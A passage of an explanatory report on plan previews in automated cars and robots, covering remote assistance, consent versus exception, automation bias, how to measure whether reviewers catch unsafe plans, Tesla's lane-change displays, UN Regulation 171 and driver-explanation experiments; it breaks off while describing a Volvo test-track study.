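# Plan previews in automated vehicles and robots: what people are shown before the machine acts, and whether it helps them catch errors

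## What is a plan preview, and what is it for?

A plan preview is any display, message or simulation that shows a person what action a machine's software has chosen before the machine carries it out. Automated cars, driverless taxis, planetary rovers and factory robots all produce previews of some sort. People use them to prepare for a movement, to keep out of its way, or to stop a bad one. Stopping bad plans matters most in arguments about safety, because a company can claim that a person who looks at the plan is a check on the machine.

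Samuel Wempe, who works on government relations at the robotaxi company Motional, described an example of a plan preview in a March 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey. A car with nobody in the driving seat reaches a pick-up area where the traffic controls are unusual or the lane is blocked. It stops and sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan to an agent in Las Vegas, who approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row to reach an outer lane. Before moving, the car checks its surroundings again and stays where it is if something is now in its path. Wempe added that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% at the time of the letter. Seven companies answered Markey's questions about their remote staff, and his office published the answers in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026),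 *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from the self-driving truck company Aurora.

Motional's car runs on an automated driving system, the software and sensors that drive a vehicle without a person supervising from the driving seat. The agent provides remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman contrasts this with remote driving, where a distant human steers and takes primary responsibility for safety. In his summary, the industry holds that a remote worker without a steering wheel is not driving, so the computer is responsible. For previews, the agent is still a supervisor, meaning a person who can stop, change or approve what the machine is about to do.

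### From sensors to preview

A preview is a picture or description of the plan that the software has chosen, such as a coloured line over a camera image. To choose a plan, the software first uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to build a world model, its internal picture of the surroundings and of how they will change. The model might identify one shape as a parked van and another as a cyclist who will reach the corner in two seconds. The cyclist's expected path, with its timing, is a predicted trajectory, and the term also covers the path that the taxi computes for itself. The software then generates candidate plans, such as waiting, passing the van on the left, or backing up to take another lane. It scores them for things like collision risk, traffic rules and progress, and the best becomes the chosen plan. The preview often shows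 some of the world model along with this plan.

Some machines combine these steps, and some show more than one candidate plan. In Motional's *Smart Choices*, an undated article, product manager Obinna Asinugo explains that a stopped car has usually generated several solutions already and that the agent's job is to check which one to take. A Waymo patent application by Winter and Nihalani, *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions*, describes a screen that draws one or more proposed trajectories over a view of the road ahead. The application documents a design, and Waymo's staff may use something different.

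Displays that draw a vehicle's path are older than automated cars. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed laying a "predictor" over the slow, jerky video or sonar pictures from a submersible. In his simulations, operators using the predictor kept good control in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. The predictor projected an operator's manual steering commands forward in time, whereas a plan preview shows a choice that the machine has made.

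That choice depends on the world model, and so does the preview. If the software has classed a flooded dip as dry road, the line on the screen runs straight through the water and looks like any other line. The supervisor can notice the error only with independent evidence, meaning information about the scene that did not pass through the world model, such as a look through the windscreen, an unprocessed camera picture or a call from the police. Company descriptions do not always make clear whether staff have such evidence. Christopher Nalevanko of the robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that its remote staff can see what the driving system sees and the actions it intends to take. What the system "sees" could be the camera picture or the objects the software has recognised in it, and only the camera picture would expose a wrong label.

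### What the person can do with it

People shown similar previews can have very different powers to intervene. A car with driver assistance steers and brakes itself, but the person in the driving seat must supervise it and stays responsible. The dashboard screen may show the planned path as a line, which the driver compares with the road, braking or steering if the two disagree. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi may see much the same line, but does not have to check it and has no pedals to use.

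An announcement is a preview meant to help people prepare for what the machine will do. A voice or chime signals that the car is about to change lanes, so the driver can look in the mirror, put a hand on the wheel, or cancel the manoeuvre. The announcement must come early enough for the driver to do these things. If it comes half a second before the car moves, it does little more than describe what the car is doing.

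A proposal to approve works differently because the person's answer is part of the procedure. Motional's stopped taxi sends proposals, as do the vehicles of May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle operator. Nicole DuPuis, May Mobility's policy lead, told Markey that its agents can only suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes, where a choice may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. French rules include the same task. DGITM (2024), the transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, lists acknowledging manoeuvres that the system proposes as a form of remote intervention, along with instructing the system to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre. Only an authorised person with the right driving licence may do any of these.

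Some plan previews are simulations that people review before they send any commands. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a rover that has begun to drive off course, and operators need to catch the error before transmission. Factory engineers can likewise run a robot's program on a virtual copy of the work cell before the real arm moves. These reviewers often have hours to check a plan, while a remote agent has seconds. Their review also depends heavily on how well the simulated ground or virtual cell matches the real one.

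Signals to bystanders are related to these four kinds, although bystanders don't approve anything. A mobile robot may project an arrow on the floor to show where it will turn, so that pedestrians can step aside. The movement itself can also be the signal. Engineers use the term "legible motion" for movement shaped so that an onlooker can tell early which goal the machine is heading for. An arm reaching for the left of two cups may swing a little wide to the left, even though a direct path would be more efficient. Bystanders need to coordinate with the robot rather than judge its plan, so the test of such a signal is whether they predict the movement correctly and in time.

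Wempe wrote that path plans reviewed by humans can also become "high-confidence training data" for Motional's software. An undated article from Motional describes new models that would suggest solutions to remote agents, who would judge the suggestions before the company loaded the models into its cars. If an agent approves a poor path under such an arrangement, the mistake may end up in the data that shapes later plans.

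### Consent and exception

With any of these previews, it matters what the machine does if the person does nothing. Under consent, it acts only after approval, as when a taxi waits for an agent's yes. Under exception, it acts unless somebody stops it, as when a car announces a lane change and then makes it.

The distinction has a long history in engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and arms, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer does everything without human direction. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human time to stop the action before carrying it out. Critics later objected that the scale doesn't help designers choose a level, though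 it was not intended to.

The names come from aviation. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report by Billings (1991), contrasted management by consent with management by exception. His example of consent was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. He knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way. For exception, he gave the ordinary flight management computer, which would fly the entire mission as programmed unless the pilots changed the goals. By the definitions above, a yaw damper (a device that steadies the aircraft's nose from side to side) also runs by exception, since it keeps working while the pilot does nothing, though Billings suggested that it arguably runs by consent because pilots can switch it off.

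If a supervisor is distracted, a bad plan goes ahead under exception, while under consent the machine waits. Waiting is usually safer but always slower, and the delay gives supervisors a reason to approve plans quickly. Real systems also mix the rules. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey that Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests on their own before an agent answers, and that they can reject the agent's advice.

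Billings favoured consent because it would keep pilots involved, aware of what the system was about to do, and able to step in. But he said the consent had to be informed, and he thought researchers did not yet know how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory". He also warned that pilots resent tasks that serve only to prove they are still there, and find ways round them. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, were less hopeful about the role. They class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop performance, along with monitoring a process and watching for critical events. By that classification, pressing "approve" does not bring a person back into the loop. Which view fits better depends on how much of the problem the approver has to work out herself, which varies between approval screens.

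### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency is monitoring the machine too little. The two often occur together, and writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably, but they need different remedies.

Suppose the line on a car's screen runs into a lane that a road crew has closed. A complacent driver is reading a message on his phone and sees neither the line nor the cones. A driver with automation bias looks up, sees the line running between the cones, and assumes the car has found a gap. Both cars hit the cones. An alarm that brings the driver's eyes back to the road might have prevented the first crash, but it would probably have done little for the second driver, who had already seen the cones and gave them too little weight.

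Billings describes a real case closer to complacency. In two crashes in the United States, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, the crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before take-off as their procedures required, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work. Designers had meant such warnings as a backup, but according to incident reports, pilots had come to rely on them as the main defence after long periods of dependable service. Billings wrote only that this reliance "may have affected" the crews, and an accident record can hardly support a stronger claim. The job itself encourages such reliance. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with very high levels of responsibility and "very little to do".

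Both tendencies can lead to rubber-stamping, which means approving nearly every plan whether or not it is sound. The term describes the pattern of approvals, whatever its cause. An attentive and sceptical agent may also rubber-stamp plans when there are only four seconds for each request and more requests are waiting.

### How to measure a rubber stamp

The share of decisions a reviewer gets right is a poor measure here. If 20 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, a reviewer who approves every plan is right 98% of the time. A reviewer who examines each plan, rejects 15 of the 20 unsafe ones, and wrongly rejects 30 of the 980 sound ones is right 96.5% of the time.

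| | Approves everything | Examines each plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans rejected, of 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Sound plans rejected, of 980 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 965 (96.5%) |
| Catch rate | 0% | 75% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 3.1% |

The rubber-stamping reviewer scores higher on accuracy, despite letting through four times as many unsafe plans. The catch rate, the share of unsafe plans that a reviewer rejects, ranks the two correctly. But a reviewer who rejects every plan has a catch rate of 100% and keeps the fleet from moving at all. Evaluations therefore have to report the catch rate together with the false rejection rate, the share of sound plans that a reviewer rejects.

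As the machine improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to be more accurate than someone who approves every plan. The reviewer must catch more unsafe plans than the number of sound plans she wrongly rejects. If p is the share of unsafe plans, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, the condition is pc > (1 − p)f. With 20 unsafe plans in 1,000 and a catch rate of 75%, she can wrongly reject at most 14 sound plans. With 2 unsafe plans in 1,000, she can wrongly reject only one, even if she catches both. But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. The careful reviewer in the example prevents 15 unsafe manoeuvres and makes 30 needless refusals, so she is the better choice if an unsafe manoeuvre is more than twice as bad as a needless refusal, which is easily the case for a taxi near a crosswalk.

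A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, since the careful reviewer approves 955 of 1,000 plans. The measures that companies describe do not show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping either. In the replies to Markey, McNamara wrote that Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, while Wempe named successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Neither gave a catch rate or a false rejection rate. If correctness means the share of right answers, it has the defect shown in the table, and a reviewer who does not look can score well on speed.

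Catch rates are also hard to estimate because unsafe plans are rare. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 unsafe plans, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 53% to 89%. An operator whose software proposes an unsafe plan twice in 1,000 requests would need about 10,000 reviewed plans to collect 20 unsafe ones, and would then have to work out which ones had been unsafe.

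## What do cars show the driver about their next move?

In a car with driver assistance, the plan preview is an animated drawing on the dashboard, along with a few messages and sounds. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a useful example because Tesla explains in its manuals what parts of the drawing stand for. Despite its name, it is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads. The version awaiting approval across the European Union is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to the European Transport Safety Council's briefing *Q&A* (2026).

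### What the drawing contains

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the US owner's manual for the Model X as of March 2025, describes what the driver sees. A steering-wheel icon turns blue when the system is engaged, and a blue line marks the driving path. Around the line, the screen shows the road and the objects the software has detected through the car's cameras, such as vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists. It highlights the objects the system is prioritising at that moment. If traffic ahead slows, blue arrows appear in the lane while the car adjusts its following distance.

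On a highway, the car displays a message about an action such as a lane change. It displays another when the speed limit, road type or traffic is keeping it below the speed the driver set. The driver can also choose to be alerted to an upcoming lane change by a chime, a vibration or both.

Some of these elements show what the car has detected and others show what it plans to do, and a driver who confuses the two can misread the screen. The middle column below is an inference from Tesla's descriptions.

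| On the screen | What it reflects | What the driver still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs | Detection | Where the software expects each one to go |
| Highlighted object | Detection, as used in planning | Whether the car will brake, wait or steer round it |
| Blue line | Planned path | How fast the car will travel along it |
| Lane-change message or chime | Chosen manoeuvre | Whether the software has judged the gap correctly |
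| Maximum speed | Detected speed limit and driver's settings | The speed the car has chosen within that limit |

Tesla does not list the predicted paths of other road users among the things the screen draws, although a lane change depends on them. Suppose a car in the next lane is 40 metres behind and closing at 30 km/h, so that it will draw level in just under five seconds. The software might have good reason to predict that the car will slow down, or it might have underestimated the car's speed. Either way, the driver would see a car shape behind her and a line bending into that car's lane. To judge whether the gap is safe, she has to look in the mirror and make her own prediction.

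The drawing can also leave out things that the planner uses. Tesla cautions that it "may not be a holistic representation" of the objects, road markings and signals the system considers, because some of the camera data it uses may not appear on the screen. If a cyclist is missing from the drawing, the software may have failed to detect her, or it may be steering round her without drawing her. The safe response is to assume that it failed to detect her, though some of the resulting interventions will be unnecessary and would count as false rejections. A pedestrian on the screen shows only that some part of the software detected one, and the car may still be about to drive on. Highlighting helps, but a pedestrian without a highlight might be irrelevant to the plan or wrongly ignored by it.

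Tesla also tells drivers never to predict when and where the system will stop at an intersection or continue through it, and warns that the car's behaviour may appear inconsistent. A driver following that instruction would not take a blue line through a junction as evidence that the car had detected the lights correctly. They would use the preview to look for reasons to intervene, and would never relax because it looked right.

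Displays vary with the country and the software version. Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for the Model S in the Netherlands, as it stood in June 2026, gives the same caution about the drawing but doesn't mention the blue line or the lane-change chime. The omission doesn't prove that either has been removed from the car. Tesla's support page of the same name, as it stood in August 2026, still describes a blue line showing the driving path.

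Reading the screen takes the driver's eyes off the road, and at 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second. Tesla's cabin camera monitors where drivers look, and the car displays a warning if they repeatedly look away. Watching the road matters even more in cars that allow hands-free driving. The US edition of March 2025 required hands on the wheel at all times, whereas the Dutch edition allows hands-free operation if the driver's hands are empty and ready to take over. A driver looking in the mirror can still notice a chime or vibration, but these carry far less information than the drawing on the screen.

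### From confirming lane changes to cancelling them

Teslas once changed lanes only with the driver's approval, but now do so unless the driver intervenes. In May 2015, the company began requiring drivers to flick the turn stalk before the car would change lanes, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in "Tesla's Robocar to Driver: Accept the Liability, Buster".

Navigate on Autopilot, which Tesla released in the United States in October 2018, still required drivers to confirm lane changes. The feature guides a car along a highway from on-ramp to off-ramp and suggests lane changes. According to the Tesla manual chapter *Navigate on Autopilot*, the car proposes a change to prepare for an exit, to go faster (up to the speed the driver set), or to leave the passing lane when it isn't overtaking. The instrument panel shades the lane the car would enter and displays a request for confirmation.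 The driver agrees by using the turn signal or pulling the Autopilot stalk. If the driver doesn't respond within three seconds, a chime sounds. If the car needs to change lanes to stay on its route, a message showing the reason also appears above the list of turns.

In its launch announcement, reprinted by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, Tesla promised that later versions would let customers turn off the confirmation request. Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (3 April 2019) announced this setting. With confirmation off, the car displayed a visual prompt and then changed lanes, but only if it detected hands on the wheel. Drivers could add a chime and, in cars built after August 2017, a steering-wheel vibration. They could cancel the lane change with the turn signal or by pressing a pop-up on the touchscreen.

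In the original version, the car stayed in its lane if the driver missed the chime, but with confirmation off, it changed lanes unless she stopped it. Someone who borrowed a Tesla with a different setting from her own could easily misinterpret the chime.

Tesla defended the change with its own data. Its drivers had travelled more than 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot and completed more than 9 million suggested lane changes. Testing with confirmation off had covered more than half a million miles. After reviewing cases where drivers took over, the company found the feature comparably safe with and without confirmation "when used properly".

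That condition excludes drivers who aren't paying attention, for whom the request for confirmation matters most. The sample was also too small to compare the rates of rare crashes, since half a million miles would include only about 70,000 lane changes at the overall rate of about one every seven miles. Takeovers are not comparable between the two versions, because a driver can reject a bad suggestion without taking over when confirmation is on, simply by ignoring it, but has to act when confirmation is off. Tesla did not report how many suggestions drivers refused, so outsiders could not estimate how often the request had stopped a bad lane change.

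An independent test the following month was much less favourable. Consumer Reports' *Tesla's Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019) describes a system that cut in front of other cars without leaving enough space. Several law enforcement representatives told the organisation that the system also overtook in ways that broke state laws. Drivers often had to step in. Jake Fisher, who directed Consumer Reports' car testing, said the system didn't appear to react to brake lights or turn signals. The published summary gives no count of interventions, and software from 2019 is weak evidence about today's cars. But a driver could catch these faults by looking at the surrounding traffic, and a shaded lane on the screen would not reveal them. Testers looking for faults probably also catch more of them than an owner driving home from work.

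Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does not prompt the driver to confirm lane changes. Tesla notes this difference from its older highway feature in both the US and Dutch editions. The turn signal, which drivers once used to approve lane changes, now lets them request one. The US edition also has a setting that reduces the number of lane changes for the current drive, though the car still makes those needed to follow the route.

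Stopping a lane change may take more effort in some versions. In the US edition, drivers can stop one by cancelling the turn signal. In the Dutch edition, Tesla warns that the turn signal may not cancel a manoeuvre already in progress, and tells drivers to use the steering wheel or other controls. Neither edition states how many seconds pass between the notice and the movement, so it is unclear whether the notice comes early enough to act on.

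### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect in September 2024 and sets out how vehicles with driver assistance can be approved in the countries that apply it. It assumes that the better a system works, the more a driver will trust it and the less she will supervise it, so it requires "sufficient information to enable the driver to supervise the assistance provided". On its own, that phrase would allow many different displays.

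The regulation divides a lane change into stages. First, the indicators come on and the car moves sideways towards the line. The manoeuvre itself starts when a front tyre crosses the marking and ends when the rear wheels are fully across. If the car first notifies the driver when the indicators come on, the driver has only until that tyre crosses the marking to keep the car in its lane.

Designers must make the system follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres it starts itself, but the system need not ensure compliance in manoeuvres the driver starts. The drafters of these requirements accepted that full compliance might not be achievable because rules vary between countries, and they relied on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. So the driver has to catch illegal plans as well as dangerous ones, but a path line looks the same whether or not the manoeuvre is legal.

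The regulation also requires cars to monitor drivers for signs that they have stopped supervising. A car can detect hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, but the drafters acknowledge that it cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. This monitoring could catch a complacent driver but would probably miss one with automation bias, because that driver's eyes are on the road.

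The first set of amendments, known as the 01 series, added provisions for systems to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip some requests to put hands on the wheel. *UN R171* (2024), a page on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, lists the series as adopted, and it became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2025). Regulators also removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the original version to reduce the risk of misinterpretation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025). The version under which a maker seeks approval therefore affects what its cars may do without asking.

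According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the 02 series also covers system-initiated manoeuvres away from highways and when the car doesn't ask for hands on the wheel. It strengthens driver monitoring and requires makers to report safety-critical occurrences. The original regulation limits that term to collisions that injure someone seriously enough to need medical assistance or that set off airbags or similar protection. A bad lane change that an alert driver stops would not qualify, though periodic reports might record it under another measure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), the responsible UN committee adopted the series in June 2026. Because countries have six months to object after notification, it could not become binding before the end of that year.

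Some governments questioned these extensions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) shows that in January 2026 the representative of China, which was writing its own national standard, asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not a response to safety defects. Norway's representative worried that longer hands-off periods and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to an automated driving system. Under the 02 series, the driver is responsible for checking the car's plan, but their hands may be off the wheel and the car can act without their approval.

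Any notice on a screen also appears after the software has made its decision. In May 2026, France proposed that manufacturers document the delay between a system internally initiating a function and an indication becoming visible. France wanted to correct the timings that engineers measure in approval tests, but the delay also leaves drivers less time to respond.

The Dutch authority approved Tesla's system after tests over more than a million kilometres, and Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Croatia followed, according to Fakti.bg's *Another European country approves Teslas FSD*, a Bulgarian news report. ETSC expected that EU member states might vote on wider approval on 15 December 2026. The Fakti.bg report also mentions independent audits in which cars exceeded speed limits in 30 km/h zones. Drivers can check for that error by comparing the maximum speed on the display with the road sign.

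### The case for keeping confirmation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, is stricter than the newer UN amendments. Under its *Partial automation safeguards*, a system can earn the top rating of "good" only if the driver must initiate or confirm automated lane changes. IIHS calls its approach shared control. In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, IIHS president David Harkey argues that drivers find it harder to stay focused as automation becomes more sophisticated and reliable.

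Requiring confirmation ensures that the driver does something before the car changes lanes, but she can flick a stalk out of habit without looking in the mirror. Billings's warning about perfunctory consent in aircraft applies here too. Experiments can test whether notices and requests make drivers check more carefully. Drivers do seem to want the control. In IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, survey respondents overwhelmingly preferred lane changes that the driver triggers. Tesla reported in 2019 that its early testers overwhelmingly liked using Navigate on Autopilot, but people who sign up to test new driving software are probably keener on automation than most.

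IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal, 11 poor and none good. Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and a Nissan system were marginal, and Ford's BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems were poor, according to PropertyCasualty360's insurance trade article *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). The ratings combine driver monitoring, alerts, emergency procedures and other features, so a poor rating doesn't show that a car changes lanes without the driver's confirmation. They cover software from early 2024. In 2019 Consumer Reports named Super Cruise the best of the systems it had ranked at keeping drivers engaged, so even a leading system could fall well short of the IIHS standard.

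## Do announcements and explanations make drivers better supervisors?

Researchers have tested in-car messages and displays for more than a decade. Most of their experiments end with a questionnaire about whether people felt comfortable, trusted the car and understood what it was doing. Fewer measure how quickly drivers take over, and fewer still measure whether drivers notice that a manoeuvre is wrong. A driver can like, believe and fully understand an announcement and still let the car move into the path of a motorcycle, so testing whether a plan preview helps her supervise requires measuring how she responds to a wrong manoeuvre.

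### Saying what and saying why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12 km course in a Stanford simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove the car themselves, but it braked on its own when debris or a jaywalker appeared. Three groups heard a voice message, about a second apart from the braking. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and the third heard both. A fourth group heard nothing.

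Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both this and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. Hearing the reason raised their acceptance of the system by roughly half a standard deviation. But the students who heard both messages also reported more negative feelings. A manufacturer that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would therefore probably reject the combination that went with the best driving.

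The driving result is fragile. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, and the other five (collisions, speeding, red lights, missed stop signs and driving time) showed no difference. Their F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about once in 90 experiments. A standard correction for six comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0083, which this result does not meet.

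Even if the effect is real, it concerns how well people steered, not how well they checked the car. The researchers had told the students that the car would brake only for safety, and it did. Every message was true, so students lost nothing by never questioning one. The lane-change chime in Tesla's cars resembles the "what" message, since it announces an action without a reason, but we can't tell from Koo and colleagues' results whether drivers who hear it miss more bad lane changes.

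### Notice, hindsight and permission

A driver can do little with one second's warning. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested a longer warning in a simulated car that handled the whole driving task. Each of the 32 participants took four rides. On one, the car explained nothing. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the explanation came just after the action. On the fourth, the voice explained a proposed action and asked for approval seven seconds later, and the car did nothing if the participant refused.

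Participants trusted the ride with advance notice most. The type of ride accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust that remained after adjusting for stable differences between people, a moderate effect. Average trust across the advance and late explanations was no higher than with silence, which suggests that timing mattered more than the explanation itself. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ reliably between the rides. Du and colleagues think timing also explains some of the disagreement among earlier findings. In the studies they reviewed, explanations before an action raised trust, while an explanation after a request to take over did not, although people felt they understood the system better.

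Asking for permission had little benefit. On the questionnaire, participants reported less trust in the car when it asked than when it gave advance notice, though they placed the two rides about level when ranking all four. They also rated the car as less intelligent when it asked. These findings don't count against the IIHS confirmation rule, which is meant to keep drivers attentive whether or not they like it.

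The experiment has two limits. Each kind of ride had its own three events, such as a police car approaching from behind on one and an oversized vehicle blocking the road on another, so some of the difference in trust may come from the events. More important for supervision, every action the car took was reasonable, and the participants, as instructed, never took over. Because the car never proposed a bad action on the permission ride, the researchers couldn't measure how often people would refuse one, and a participant who said yes without listening would have performed as well as one who checked each proposal.

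### Drawing the plan on the road

A voice announcement describes one action at a time, while an augmented-reality windscreen can draw the planned path over the driver's view of the road. She sees the plan and the scene together without looking down, so she could in principle spot a path that runs into a closed lane.

Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested such a display online with 74 people over three days (*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*). It could colour the objects a simulated car detected, mark whether a pedestrian meant to cross, and draw the predicted trajectories of other vehicles and the car's own planned path. For some participants, software adjusted 16 features of the display, such as the size and transparency of the path, after each round of ratings. For others, experts or the participants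 themselves chose the settings. One group saw no display.

On the first day, ratings were similar across all of these conditions, including the one without a display. Continued adjustment on the following days raised ratings for every outcome, including trust, predictability and perceived safety. The 74 people were split into about eleven groups, with fewer than seven in each on average, so the results for any one design are uncertain.

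The software searched for settings that would raise trust and the other ratings while lowering mental effort, and it stopped early only if a participant gave a perfect score on every measure. Its objectives did not include whether people noticed a wrong path, so a display that made people trust a dangerous car completely would count as a success. Colley and colleagues warn that people who trust a car too much might fall asleep when they should be monitoring it. These objectives made sense for their study because the participants were passengers in a car that needed no supervision, but they would make less sense for the dashboard of a car with driver assistance.

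Colley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, which point to a trade-off. In one, drawing the car's own planned path increased trust, while adding the predicted trajectories of other road users increased mental effort. A driver checking a lane change would need those predictions, so they may be more useful for checking the plan than the car's own path, though they are harder to show. In another experiment, colouring the detected objects improved people's awareness of their surroundings without changing their trust or mental effort. With this display, a driver who sees an uncoloured cyclist has a cue to brake, as when a cyclist is missing from Tesla's drawing.

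### Trust that follows reliability

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (2025) describes calibrated trust as a match between a user's subjective trust and the car's objective capabilities. More trust can therefore be better or worse, depending on whether drivers trust the car too little or too much.

A preview that calibrates trust has to lower it when the car is about to perform badly, and an experiment can detect this only if the car's reliability varies. Suppose a car makes 999 of every 1,000 lane changes safely in daylight but only 970 in heavy rain. A driver who expects 990 in any weather trusts the car slightly too little in daylight and too much in the rain. If a polished display raises her expectation to 999, her trust becomes accurate in daylight but even less accurate in the rain. A questionnaire filled in after a sunny drive would show an improvement.

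The experiments by Koo and colleagues and by Du and colleagues used cars that were always right, so they cannot show whether drivers' trust became better calibrated or only increased. Higher trust would be an improvement if participants began by distrusting a perfect car. In a car that makes mistakes, the same announcement might make drivers less careful.

Showing drivers the car's uncertainty is the most direct attempt to calibrate their trust. If the software has trouble finding the lane markings, a bar or symbol can warn the driver before the car makes a mistake. According to Colley and colleagues, Beller and colleagues found that a simple face-like symbol for uncertainty raised awareness and trust, while Helldin and colleagues found that drivers shown abstract bars took control sooner and trusted the automation less. Du and colleagues summarize the two studies together as showing more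 trust and acceptance. The summaries conflict over Helldin's experiment, and Colley and colleagues' is more specific because it explicitly contrasts the two results.

If Colley and colleagues are right, the drop in trust may be desirable, because drivers who see that a system is struggling should trust it less and prepare to take over. But drivers who take over every time the bars flicker would also react sooner, so researchers would need to measure how often drivers take over unnecessarily (the false rejection rate) as well as their reaction time.

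How designers present the uncertainty also matters. According to Colley and colleagues, Kunze and colleagues found hue particularly effective for conveying urgency when a display laid the uncertainty over the scene. Colley and colleagues also warn that abstract symbols can hide where the uncertainty comes from. For example, a bar at 40% doesn't tell a driver whether to look at the faded lane line or at the van beside her. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* suggests that a warning may need to guide drivers' attention to a place as well as make them aware of a hazard. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong judgment, however, the display will show little uncertainty.

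### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested false messages, which is unusual. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated car handling situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a vehicle running a red light. Each person watched nine scenarios in three versions. The car's explanation was accurate in one version, described the action correctly but gave a wrong reason in another, and got both wrong in the third. The driving was identical in all three.

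Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanation and less confident in the car's driving, and made them want more control. More serious errors had larger effects. So people without specialist knowledge do compare what a car tells them with what they can see, at least under good conditions. The participants were watching clips of 10 to 30 seconds with nothing else to do, and they saw each scenario three times with different words, which made the contradictions easier to spot. Drivers who have heard many accurate announcements on their commute may listen less closely.

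The loss of confidence is hard to classify as good or bad calibration. The researchers scripted the explanations separately from the driving, which never changed, so people who rated the driving lower after a false explanation were misjudging it. In a real car, though, the same error might affect both. If the car says "braking for a pedestrian" with no pedestrian in sight, its model of the surroundings may include someone who isn't there, and the driver would be right to worry.

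The experiment paired false statements with correct driving, but the dangerous case for a supervisor is a smooth, plausible announcement of a manoeuvre that should not happen. In three of the original 27 scenarios, the car did drive badly, exceeding the speed limit, crossing the centre line in a turn or failing to yield properly. Kaufman and colleagues removed these from the analysis, which was reasonable for their question, but they were the only scenes in which participants could have caught the car making a driving mistake.

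The amount of detail in a message affects whether a driver can check it. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza et al., 2024) compared abstract explanations with specific ones that could reveal perception errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus. The level of detail had no significant effect on how safe passengers felt, though it did affect their wish to take over in one comparison. The researchers wondered whether passengers would want to know about such minor errors. A supervising driver has a better reason to want the detail. If the software mistakes a van for a bus, a driver who looks up can catch the error from "Bus ahead" but not from "Obstacle ahead", which is true of either vehicle.

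### Watching the road and still not acting

The best evidence on whether drivers stop a wrong manoeuvre comes from a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), in which 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it.

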